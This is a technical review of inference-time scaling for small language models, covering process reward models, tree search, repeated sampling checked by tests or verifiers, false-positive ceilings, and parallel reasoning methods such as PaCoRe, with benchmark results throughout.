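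Guan and colleagues also trained the PRM on pairs of steps instead of on the step averages themselves. The averages could separate good steps from bad ones, but even after many rollouts they were too imprecise to identify the best of several correct steps. At each point in a solution, the team took the two steps with the highest averages and the two with the lowest, and trained the PRM to score the good ones above the bad ones. With the same final 7B model, this PRM reached 89.4 on MATH and 50.0 on AIME, while a PRM trained to predict the averages directly reached 88.2 and 46.7. A scorer that judged only complete solutions, used with best-of-N, reached 82.6 and 26.7. Most of the gain therefore came from scoring and searching step by step, and a smaller part from training on pairs.

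The system got its best results by producing 64 solutions per problem with tree search and returning the one with the highest PRM score. The 7B model scored 90.0% on MATH, compared with 85.5% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 90.0% for o1-mini. On AIME 2024 it solved 16 of 30 problems (53.3%), compared with 44.6% for o1-preview and 56.7% for o1-mini. Eight of the 14 problems it missed were geometry problems that depend on a picture, which the system couldn't read. A 1.5B model with the same 7B PRM came close to the 7B model's scores, with 88.6% on MATH and 46.7% on AIME, although on its own it solved only half as many AIME problems as the 7B model did on its own.

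In one comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-72B also got extra attempts, with a 72B scorer choosing among its answers, and reached 85.8 on MATH and 36.7 on AIME. With the same number of finished solutions, 8 on MATH and 16 on AIME, the 7B system reached 89.4 and 50.0. But each finished solution from tree search takes many more tokens than an ordinary one, because the search discards most of the steps. On AIME, the model generated about 15,700 tokens per finished solution. At that rate, 64 solutions take about a million tokens per problem, and going from 16 to 64 solved one more AIME problem.

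Building the system took much less compute than training a large model. The first round of data generation ran for about two weeks on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. The next two took three days each on 60 older A100s, and the last took a week. Even if every chip had run at peak speed throughout, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. This is less than a sixth of the 7.56 × 10^23 that Liu and colleagues give for training a 7B Qwen model, and about a three-hundredth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The estimate leaves out the fine-tuning after each round.

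The first round of training depended on the 236B model's solutions, so Guan and colleagues' description of the result as reached "without distillation from superior models" is true only of the later rounds. In those rounds, the 7B model learned from solutions that its own earlier versions had found, and it ended up ahead of the 236B model on both MATH and AIME. Someone starting today could download such a large model for free, so needing one is less of an obstacle than having to train one.

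### When the scorer is wrong

A search favors any solution the PRM scores highly, including wrong ones, such as the padded and very short solutions that Snell and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues print examples of their PRMs' scoring errors. In one problem, the correct answer is 2220, the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. Guided by one of the RLHFlow PRMs, Llama 3.1 8B answered 660, which the PRM scored 0.81. With the other RLHFlow PRM, the same model found 2220, also with a score of 0.81. In a geometry problem, a solution that used the wrong side of a triangle scored at least 0.90 at every step. But when a model correctly simplified √242 to 11√2, the final line scored only 0.46.

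The two RLHFlow PRMs show how much the training data matters. Both started from Llama 3.1 8B, but one was trained on solutions by a Mistral model and the other on solutions by a DeepSeek model, which were about 40% longer on average. Searches guided by the PRM trained on DeepSeek solutions used nearly twice as many tokens for the same number of samples, apparently because each PRM favored solutions similar in length to its training data.

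More generally, a PRM is less accurate on solutions from a model other than the one that produced its training data. Completion scores measure whether that model can finish a solution, and other models write in different styles and make different mistakes. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, searches with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs sometimes did worse than a plain majority vote, while the Skywork and Qwen PRMs worked much better. Snell and colleagues avoided the problem by training their PRM on the small model's own solutions, but this approach requires training a new PRM for every model.

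Relying less on the highest score can limit the damage. With the 7B Skywork PRM, returning the top-scored answer gave between 83.0 and 85.8 on MATH-500, depending on how Liu and colleagues combined the step scores. A majority vote over the same answers gave 86.8. With the 7B Qwen PRM, all of these methods gave between 87.4 and 87.8. The Qwen PRM's developers had used a language model to remove wrong steps that the completion method had labeled as right.

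Particle filtering applies the same caution during the search. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) replaces beam search's strict ranking with weighted random draws. After each round, the system draws N partial solutions to continue. Solutions with higher PRM scores are more likely to be drawn, and the same one can be drawn more than once. In the example where the PRM wrongly gave C a score of 0.90, the paper's formula gives C a 33% chance in each draw, A 30%, B 23% and D 15%. Over four draws, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the two correct steps is kept.

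With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B passed GPT-4o on MATH-500 using four samples, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B matched o1-preview using 32. The 7B model didn't match o1-preview on AIME 2024. Puri and colleagues describe the 7B result as "o1 level", but the full o1 scored 94.8 on MATH-500, compared with 85.5 for o1-preview.

### Mathematics scorers on other subjects

Most openly available PRMs were trained on mathematics. Smirnov, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkBooster*, tried the 7B Qwen PRM on programming because they had no PRM trained for code. They gave Qwen3-8B extra compute only at steps where it seemed uncertain, and compared scorers for choosing among the alternatives. On the programming test HumanEval+, the model scored 79.3 with one attempt, 82.1 with the mathematics PRM, and 88.8 with its own confidence in its tokens as the scorer. The confidence score takes almost no extra compute.

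The PRM was of some use outside mathematics, though. When it guided beam search with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the score on GPQA Diamond's science questions rose from 70.3 to 73.2, and on HumanEval+ from 83.5 to 87.8. The gains equal six or seven questions on each test, and Smirnov and colleagues didn't report results for the same model with confidence scores, which take less compute.

Mathematics training seems to carry over better to other fields when it is given to the model that writes the answers. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) describes a 14B successor to rStar-Math trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This training used only mathematics problems, but the model's reasoning also improved in other fields. It didn't get better at general tool use or at following users' wishes.

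### Search on models that already reason at length

The small models in most of these experiments wrote short solutions. Current reasoning models check and correct their own work as they go, which leaves less for a step-by-step search to add. Smirnov and colleagues tested both Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which writes short solutions, and Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length. The number in brackets is the compute used, as a multiple of the compute for a single answer.

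| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 39.3 (1) | 75.6 (1) | 64.4 (1) |
| Majority vote over 8 | 44.7 (7) | 82.2 (8) | 73.3 (7) |
| Best of 8, chosen by PRM | 45.9 (17) | 81.1 (10) | 74.4 (9) |
| Beam search with PRM | 47.6 (410) | 71.1 (500) | 66.7 (450) |

Beam search gave the older model its best score, but it used about 24 times as much compute as best-of-N to gain less than two points. With the reasoning model on AIME 2024, it used about 60 times as much compute as majority voting and solved three fewer problems. It also scored below a single answer, though that drop could be chance, since each AIME score is an average of three runs on 30 problems. The gap between beam search and majority voting is less likely to be chance.

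The multiples of 450 and 500 are so high partly because the PRM processes the text again every time it scores a step, and a long chain of thought can have up to 250 steps in this setup. Storing and reusing the earlier computation would reduce this. But beam search guided by the model's own confidence, with no PRM, still took about 100 times the compute of a single answer on AIME 2024 and got the same score of 75.6.

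One likely reason for the failure is that a reasoning model's text doesn't divide neatly into steps, so Smirnov and colleagues had to find the boundaries from cue words. The model may also try an idea and backtrack when it fails, so a poor step in the middle is weak evidence about the final answer. A PRM trained on tidy solutions could easily drop such an attempt too early.

Extra attempts still help these models. The 7B model that had learned from R1 gained 20 points on AIME 2024 in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but their procedure could choose either best-of-N or step-by-step search, so the gain isn't evidence for step-by-step search. On current evidence, the better way to use a small reasoning model on a mathematics problem is to let it finish several solutions and take a vote. Step-by-step search may still help in code and science, where beam search beat best-of-N by 1 to 2.5 points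 on two of three tests in the gpt-oss-120b results.

Developers have meanwhile moved much of the search into training. In Red Hat's *reasoning versus inference time scaling* (2025), engineers proposed training the model to judge and refine its own drafts, so that developers spend compute on learning to search once rather than on every question. The team behind rStar-Math took a similar approach. According to *rStar2-Agent*, reinforcement learning enabled the team's 14B model to match much larger reasoning models on competition mathematics while using fewer tokens.

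## Repeated attempts at programming tasks, checked by tests

Programming suits repeated attempts better than most mathematics does, because a computer can run each attempt. If the task has tests, a system can discard the programs that fail them, without needing a process reward model, which can make errors. Brown and colleagues tested repeated attempts on the 300 software issues in SWE-bench Lite. In each attempt, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct used tools to read the code, edit it and submit a patch. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt per issue, and its coverage rose to 56% with 250 independent attempts. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%, from a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

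DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was cheap per attempt but not small, with 236 billion parameters. Each attempt cost $0.0072, so 250 attempts cost about $1.80 per issue, compared with $0.13 for one attempt by GPT-4o.

Brown and colleagues also tried much smaller models. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, the same increase in attempts took Pythia-160M from 0.27% to 57%, though the grader checked only the final answer, so some successes may be lucky guesses. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training included little code.

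### Why coverage rises slowly

Repeated attempts quickly raise the chance of solving a single problem. By the coverage formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, a model that solves an issue in 2% of its attempts has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 250 attempts.

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved only 56% of the benchmark's issues with 250 attempts at each, because the issues differ so much in difficulty. If it had the same 15.9% chance on every issue, 25 attempts would be enough to solve almost 99%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a similar example from mathematics. Llama 3 8B solves the average MATH problem 27% of the time. Ten attempts would give 96% coverage if all the problems were equally hard, but they give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

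Brown and colleagues found that coverage over a whole benchmark often follows this law:

- coverage ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))

Here a and b are positive numbers fitted to each model and benchmark. Fitting the curve to the SWE-bench Lite results for 1 and 250 attempts gives a = 1.84 and b = 0.21. The resulting curve gives 27% for five attempts, close to the 29.6% that Brown and colleagues measured, and about 70% for 2,500 attempts if the law continues to hold. The law is only approximate, and it fits poorly for Llama 3 8B on formal proofs.

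*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains where the power law comes from. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Easy problems are soon solved, so the rest of the curve depends on how many problems have a very small p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. For one problem with p = 0.5, the chance of nine failures in a row is only 0.2%. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, the law with exponent b holds for large k exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1).

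Once coverage is high, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is roughly a × k^(−b). *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) estimates b at 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. At that value, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unsolved share by a factor of only about 2.2.

### Choosing which attempt to submit

The 56% on SWE-bench Lite relies on the benchmark's tests, which developers wrote for the real fix. Someone with a new bug usually has only the project's existing tests, which failed to catch it, so they need another way to choose among the patches.

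The usual methods of choosing an answer improve little with extra attempts. Majority voting, for example, fails when the correct answer turns up only once in a thousand attempts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, Llama 3 8B's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues chose answers by majority vote, by a reward model's scores and by a mixture of the two, and the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

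Most recent systems for fixing software issues use a language model to judge the patches. In *SWE-World* (2026), a 32B verifier simulates a test run by reading each patch and predicting a test report, and the system submits the patch with the best predicted results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues, this raised the share solved by a 32B coding model from 55.0% with one attempt to 68.2% with eight. Two other verifiers produced much smaller gains with patches from the same model.

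*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) used openly available verifiers to choose among up to 32 patches. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) tested an Nvidia model that judges its own attempts. The table shows how many percentage points selection added to scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Coding model | Attempts | Verifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-World*, 32B | 8 | its own 32B verifier | 13.2 |
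| *SWE-World*, 32B | 8 | OpenHands, 32B | 4.6 |
| *SWE-World*, 32B | 8 | R2E-Gym, 14B | 4.4 |
| *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, smaller models | up to 32 | openly available verifiers | up to 7.9 |
| *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, 32B | up to 32 | openly available verifiers | up to 4.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 3 | the model itself | 1.1 |

The gains depend more on the verifier than on the number of attempts. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, the patches the verifier chose from 16 attempts had a success rate 15 points below coverage, the share of tasks solved by at least one attempt. This gap widened as the number of attempts grew. With the R2E-Gym verifier, results stopped improving after about five attempts.

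Better training can also quickly surpass the gains from choosing among many attempts. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a 32B model that solves 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt, while two earlier 32B systems solved 59.0% and 49.4% with 16 attempts each. The model used to judge the attempts may also be larger than the one that produces them. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), Qwen3-32B writes 16 patches per issue, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplies the criteria for choosing among them. Such a system still depends on a large model, though it may use it less.

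A verifier can do harm when there is only one attempt to judge. Iyengar took stored attempts by a 32B agent and discarded every patch that a language model gave less than a 50% chance of being right. With one attempt per issue, this cut the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system discarded good patches and had no others to replace them.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

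Even a good set of tests covers only some of the inputs a program might receive. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examined how this affects the case for small models. They used at least 200 programs per HumanEval task from each model, and 1,000 from Command Light, which often failed to produce any passing program. They used the benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier, then checked the passing programs against HumanEval+, which has many more tests for the same tasks, and counted a program as right only if it passed those too. They did the same with 50 programs per task on MBPP, another set of simple Python problems.

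Many of the programs that passed the tests were wrong. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list, and a model's program also rounded each number down to an integer. The ordinary tests contained only integers, so the program passed. Other programs broke on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs. The wrong programs were also less readable, with more violations of the naming and commenting rules in the prompt.

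The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Some models' passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. These models can't catch up no matter how many attempts they make, because more attempts increase the chance that a program passes the tests but not the chance that a passing program is correct.

The number of attempts matters too, because a task that a model has already failed several times is probably hard. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. Every correct program passes the tests, and so does a quarter of the incorrect ones. The next table gives the chances for each attempt, given that all earlier ones failed the tests.

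| Attempt | Right and passes | Wrong and passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does ten times as much, the model isn't worth using. In the experiments, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models that Stroebl and colleagues plotted.

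These low numbers depend on treating a wrong program as worse than none. If both count as failures, as on a benchmark, extra attempts never lower the expected score. The best number of attempts was also much higher for the Code Llama and Command models when wrong programs did little harm, because their share of wrong programs rose more gradually. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain this more gradual rise.

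*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had accepted, and found more errors among answers to problems that had taken more attempts. Language models doing the same job missed some of these errors.

### The ceiling on accuracy

A short formula shows how far imperfect tests can take a model. Let p be the share of attempts that are right, T the chance that a right attempt passes, and F the chance that a wrong one passes. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways:

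- it is right and passes, with probability p × T
- it is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − p) × F
- it fails the tests, and the model tries again

With an unlimited budget, some attempt eventually passes. The chance that it is right is the first probability divided by the sum of the first two:

- ceiling = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

If a small model has p = 0.3 and the tests pass every right program and 10% of wrong ones, its accuracy can't exceed 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07), or about 81%. A strong model that is right 90% of the time on its first attempt stays ahead however many attempts the small one makes. Iyengar also gives the accuracy for a limited number of attempts, which in this example is 30% for one, 73% for five and 80% for ten, so attempts beyond the tenth add almost nothing.

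The next table gives the ceiling for other values, assuming again that every right program passes.

| Share of attempts that are right | 10% of wrong programs pass | 1% pass | 0.1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 81% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

The tests therefore need to be much stricter for a weak model than for a strong one. To reach 90%, a model with p = 0.3 needs tests that fewer than 5% of wrong programs pass. For a model with p = 0.02, the kind of case where 250 attempts look so effective, the limit is about 0.2%. Rejecting correct programs does less damage. If only 80% of them pass in the original example, the ceiling falls from 81% to 77%. If no wrong programs pass, rejecting correct ones only increases the number of attempts needed.

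Iyengar reports that F, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, rises with the strength of the model on HumanEval's ordinary tests, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model's mistakes are subtler, so more of them pass the tests, but it makes far fewer mistakes. If the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, Iyengar's values of F imply that about 3% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's.

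The formula applies when the verifier only accepts or rejects, and the system submits any accepted attempt. A verifier that gives scores can do better, because the system can submit the attempt with the highest score. Accuracy then depends on how often the top-scoring attempts are right. On SWE-bench Verified, submitting the top-scoring attempt worked better than every pass mark Iyengar tried once there were at least two attempts to choose from. But on the science questions in GPQA, the answers with the highest combined score from a group of verifiers were right about 43% of the time, while filtering with a single call to a language-model judge gave 46% to 49%.

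### Better tests and proof checkers

One reply to Stroebl and colleagues is to write better tests, which lowers F. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, shows how much room there is for improvement. Expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold cut measured coverage by 19% to 29% in the worst cases. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, an automated search found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Accidental passes are probably far less common, because the search was looking for weak spots, but making many attempts and keeping whatever passes is a search of the same kind.

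Strict tests can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP in which the original tests passed 15.3% of the programs that the extended tests rejected, and only about half of those programs were wrong. Errors in the extended tests may therefore explain part of the problem that Stroebl and colleagues measured on MBPP, although those researchers removed 28 tasks on which every model's passing programs failed the extended tests. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite have tests that can give different results for the same patch. They also ran the published correct solutions to 122 CodeContests problems, and for 35 of the problems, at least one solution failed. Some of these tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several.

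Developers may also have a model write the tests. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to repair weak benchmarks rejected the correct patch. Automatic checks on the tests can help. *ProgramBench* (2026), in which models rebuild whole programs, has models generate the tests and then applies quality rules to them. The rules cut the share of tests that a dummy program could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%, and its developers then deleted the tests that the dummy program still passed. A test that a dummy program fails may still miss subtle mistakes, though.

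A proof checker reduces F to practically zero. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a model can keep trying without building up false positives. Brown and colleagues found that, with enough attempts, Llama 3 8B could prove more of the formal statements in the MiniF2F benchmark than GPT-4o proved in a single attempt.

Checking software by proof requires more than a program. *AlgoVeri* (2026) asks models for the program, a specification that defines correct behavior, and a proof that the program meets the specification. In *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), a model searches for the proof, but the program and specification must already be written in Lean. If the specification leaves something out, a program can meet it and still do the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of five formal benchmarks that found 4,833 possible flaws, including statements that were trivially true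 and statements that nobody could prove. Auditors had mechanically proved 398 of the findings. A proof checker therefore replaces reliance on tests with reliance on the specification, which is an improvement mainly when a person can read and check it.

### Checking the same answer twice

When the verifier is a language model, its verdict can change from one call to the next, so one option is to ask it several times and take a majority vote. Iyengar (October 2026) works out when this raises the ceiling. Let T and F be the chances that right and wrong answers pass one check, and T′ and F′ the chances that they pass the majority vote. The vote raises the ceiling if F′/F is smaller than T′/T and lowers it if F′/F is larger. A vote that accepts more wrong answers can therefore still help if it increases the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor.

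Iyengar tested this by having eight language models judge answers from Llama 3.1 70B. The test compared the results of calling one randomly chosen judge once and of taking a vote over nine calls. The figures are the changes in the two acceptance rates, as multiples, and the change in the share of questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Change in accuracy |
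|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | × 1.05 | × 1.03 | −0.3 to +0.1 points |
| GPQA | × 0.75 | × 1.07 | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, the extra calls were wasted because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, most wrong answers were accepted by only a minority of the judges, so the vote rejected more of them. The gain grew from 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers to 4.8 points with 64.

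*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) is more positive about repeated checks. It combines them with finer-grained scores and separate criteria, and reports that all three help in choosing among long attempts at tasks such as coding. The Nemotron developers used this method for their model's self-checks and gained 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 2.4 on the harder SWE-bench Pro and 1.9 on a multilingual version. These gains are small, but the model had only three attempts to choose from.

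Ordinary tests are a special case of Iyengar's rule. A program that passes a reliable test once will pass it every time, so rerunning the test leaves T and F unchanged. Repetition helps only when a test gives inconsistent results, like those Brown and colleagues found. Otherwise, a developer has to write different tests to catch more wrong programs.

### Dividing attempts among many problems

Someone with a hundred bugs to fix also has to decide how many attempts to make on each. If they work on one bug until a patch passes before moving to the next, a single hopeless bug can use up the whole budget. Meir and colleagues instead make one attempt at every problem, set aside the ones that pass, and repeat with the rest. On the DeepSeek attempts that Brown and colleagues had published, this reached the same coverage of SWE-bench Lite with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts than working on one problem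 at a time. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, since most people would give up on a hopeless bug long before the budget ran out. Meir and colleagues also prove that their method is the best policy for independent attempts when nobody knows in advance which problems are hard. This holds even if the verifier makes mistakes, as long as its false positive and false negative rates add up to less than 100%.

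*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) considers a developer who does know something about the problems. If k attempts are already planned, one more adds p × (1 − p)^k to coverage, where p is the model's chance of solving the problem on each attempt. This gain is largest at p = 1/(k + 1). With 16 attempts planned, another one therefore helps most on a problem that the model solves about once in 17 tries, where it adds 2.2 percentage points to the chance of success. It adds only 0.1 points for a problem with p = 0.001, and almost nothing for one with p = 0.5, because the earlier attempts will almost certainly have solved it. Of 221 papers on dividing up inference compute, Bae found at least 13 that give the most attempts to the hardest problems. That works well when the model can solve most of them, but on hard benchmarks it wastes attempts on problems that are out of the model's reach.

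The hard part is knowing p. Bae compared using another model's past results on the same problems as a guide with trying the problems in turn, at an average of 16 attempts per problem. The guide raised the share of problems Llama 3 8B solved from 5.5% to 9.5% on CodeContests and from 40.0% to 42.1% on formal proofs. The largest gains were about 14 points, for very weak models on MATH. Having strong language models guess each problem's difficulty from its text hardly helped the weakest models. Someone fixing new bugs has no past results to use, so trying the bugs in turn is the practical choice.

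Bae also found that the benefit of knowing which problems were solvable stayed about the same when the verifier rejected 20% of right answers, but almost vanished when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. The models solved between 1% and 9% of these problems on an average attempt, so at that 5% rate, wrong answers passed about as often as right ones, or more often. Most of the unsolvable problems then left the queue because the verifier had accepted a wrong answer.

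*SWE-Replay* (2026) describes a method that reuses earlier attempts instead of starting every new one from scratch. On SWE-bench Verified, the method cut the cost of repeated attempts by up to 17.4% and solved more issues.

The same compute budget could instead be used to run a larger model. Iyengar compared the options on CodeContests, using each problem's example tests to choose programs and the full set of tests to grade them. Llama 3 70B used up to about 11 times as much compute per attempt as the 8B version, but always choosing the strongest model came within one percentage point of the best plan on average. On MATH, with a simulated verifier, small models had a clear advantage when the budget was too small for even one attempt by the 70B model, and three attempts by the 8B model reached 36%. With large budgets, always choosing the strongest model was again close to the best plan.

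## An 8B and a 4B model that spend about two million tokens on a problem

By early 2026, models with 3 to 8 billion parameters could write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning about one problem. Two research teams had such models write many chains of reasoning and combine the results. PaCoRe-8B scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on a mathematics contest, and QED-Nano, a 4B model, came close to Gemini 3 Pro at writing olympiad proofs. Each used about two million tokens per problem.

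### How small models learned to reason at length

Small models learned to write long chains of thought mainly from larger models. In distillation, a large reasoning model solves many problems, and the developer trains the small model to reproduce the full text of its solutions, including the checks and changes of approach. The 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions was an early example. Distillation is usually followed by reinforcement learning, in which the small model attempts problems with known answers, a program or another model checks the results, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely.

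Nanbeige4.1-3B, a model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, went through both stages. *Nanbeige 4.1-3B* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how each solution in the fine-tuning data was repeatedly criticized and revised, after which another model wrote a clean chain of thought leading to the finished version. The developers fine-tuned their 3B model on texts of up to 256,000 tokens and then applied several rounds of reinforcement learning. On the first AIME of 2026, the model scored 87.4, against 87.3 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 89.2 for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, it scored 76.9, against 66.0 and 68.7 for the same two models. The model had most of its strength in mathematics before reinforcement learning, which raised its score from 74.3 to 77.9 on the November contest of HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students.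 Reinforcement learning helped more in programming, raising the LiveCodeBench score from 62.0 to 76.9.

Both larger Qwen models use only about 3 billion parameters for each token, which is what "A3B" means. Compared with them, the small model saves memory but very little arithmetic.

PaCoRe-8B started from Qwen3-8B-Base, the version of Qwen3-8B that has not been trained to answer questions. In *PaCoRe*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on 10.2 million examples written by several frontier models. The examples total about 60 billion tokens, and the model trained on them nearly three times on average, for 165 billion tokens in all. By the 6ND rule, that takes about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly half a percent of the compute Alibaba used to train the original model, not counting the compute the frontier models used to write the examples. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the resulting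 model, which the paper calls RLVR-8B, scored 75.4% on the February 2025 HMMT with an average of 48,000 tokens per answer.

### Where a single chain stops

A model can continue its chain of thought only until it fills its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Hu and colleagues allowed their model 131,072 tokens. A chain can stop being useful well before that, because the model has not been trained on chains that long. During reinforcement learning, RLVR-8B wrote at most about 64,000 tokens per answer. On Apex, a set of very hard contest problems, its answers averaged 65,000 tokens and it scored 0.0%.

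*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) measured the limit for another small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. With a single chain, accuracy dropped sharply beyond about 32,000 tokens. Voting over several chains, or having the model read them and write a new answer, kept helping at larger budgets.

Training on examples of long reasoning doesn't remove the limit by itself. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4B model on proofs of up to 45,000 tokens. The model then often wrote hundreds of thousands of tokens, mostly on problems it was getting wrong, and repeated itself until its context window was full. Reinforcement learning on chains of that length is also impractical, because a single reward at the end is a very noisy signal of which parts helped.

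Both teams therefore end each chain at a manageable length, keep a short record of it, and start new chains that read the record.

### PaCoRe's rounds

At its highest setting, PaCoRe handles a problem like this:

1. The model writes 32 independent answers, each with its own chain of thought.
2. The system deletes the chains of thought and keeps only the 32 conclusions, the short text that the model writes after it has finished reasoning.
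3. The model reads the problem and all 32 conclusions, then reasons again and writes its own answer. It does this four times, independently.
4. The system keeps the four new conclusions. The model reads them and writes the final answer.

That makes 37 chains, which average about 49,000 tokens each on HMMT, or 1.8 million in total. The first 32 together are more than ten times as long as the context window, but their conclusions fit easily. When Hu and colleagues passed on the complete chains instead, accuracy fell as compute grew. They also tried running the chains one after another, with each reading only the conclusion before it, but this worked less well than running the same number in parallel.

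Ordinary reasoning models are not very good at step 3. Hu and colleagues found that on problems with short answers, these models tend to return the most common answer among the conclusions. On programming problems, they often ignore the conclusions and start again, which wastes the work done in the first round. The team therefore trained RLVR-8B for another 700 steps of reinforcement learning to read 16 to 24 stored answers and write a correct one.

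If most of the stored answers to a problem were right, the model could earn its reward by copying the majority. So for mathematics, the team began with problems on which one to eight of the 24 stored answers were right. After 250 steps, they narrowed the set to problems that the partly trained model solved only some of the time.

During this training, the model became more likely to write a correct answer after reading only wrong ones. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that it learned to build a solution from parts of failed ones. But this likelihood would also rise if the model got better at solving problems from scratch.

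### PaCoRe against voting and against larger models

On HMMT, majority voting over RLVR-8B's answers stopped improving beyond 16 answers. It scored 82.3% with 4 answers, 85.9% with 16, 85.1% with 64 and 84.7% with 256, which took 12.4 million tokens per problem. More answers didn't help on the remaining problems because the most common answer was wrong. PaCoRe's lowest setting, which generates four initial answers and then a final one, scored 88.1% with about a fiftieth as many tokens. Its highest setting scored 94.5%, compared with 93.2% for GPT-5, which used 16,000 tokens.

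Each score averages 64 runs, but the lead over GPT-5 is less than half a problem on a 30-problem contest, so it is fairer to call the result a tie. Hu and colleagues kept the 2025 contests out of PaCoRe's training problems.

The next table gives the full results. All the larger models answered once. The numbers in brackets are thousands of tokens per problem.

| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | Apex | LiveCodeBench | Humanity's Last Exam (text) | MultiChallenge |
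|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.5 (13) | 93.2 (16) | 72.9 (26) | 1.0 (33) | 83.5 (13) | 26.0 (14) | 71.1 (5) |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.6 (26) | 82.3 (32) | 71.7 (34) | 3.3 (46) | 74.5 (21) | 18.2 (23) | 60.3 (1.6) |
| GLM-4.6 | 92.3 (20) | 88.7 (25) | 73.5 (37) | 0.7 (53) | 79.5 (19) | 17.2 (21) | 54.9 (2.2) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90.2 (16) | 86.1 (20) | 63.0 (27) | 1.4 (36) | 74.9 (11) | 19.3 (18) | 54.4 (1.1) |
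| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95.3 (25) | 86.5 (33) | 76.5 (44) | 0.8 (60) | 79.2 (25) | 23.9 (29) | 66.4 (1.6) |
| RLVR-8B, one answer | 84.1 (50) | 75.4 (48) | 64.6 (56) | 0.0 (65) | 70.6 (34) | 9.3 (35) | 33.3 (1.7) |
| PaCoRe-8B, low | 89.7 (255) | 88.1 (243) | 76.1 (306) | 0.7 (362) | 75.8 (188) | 13.0 (196) | 41.8 (13) |
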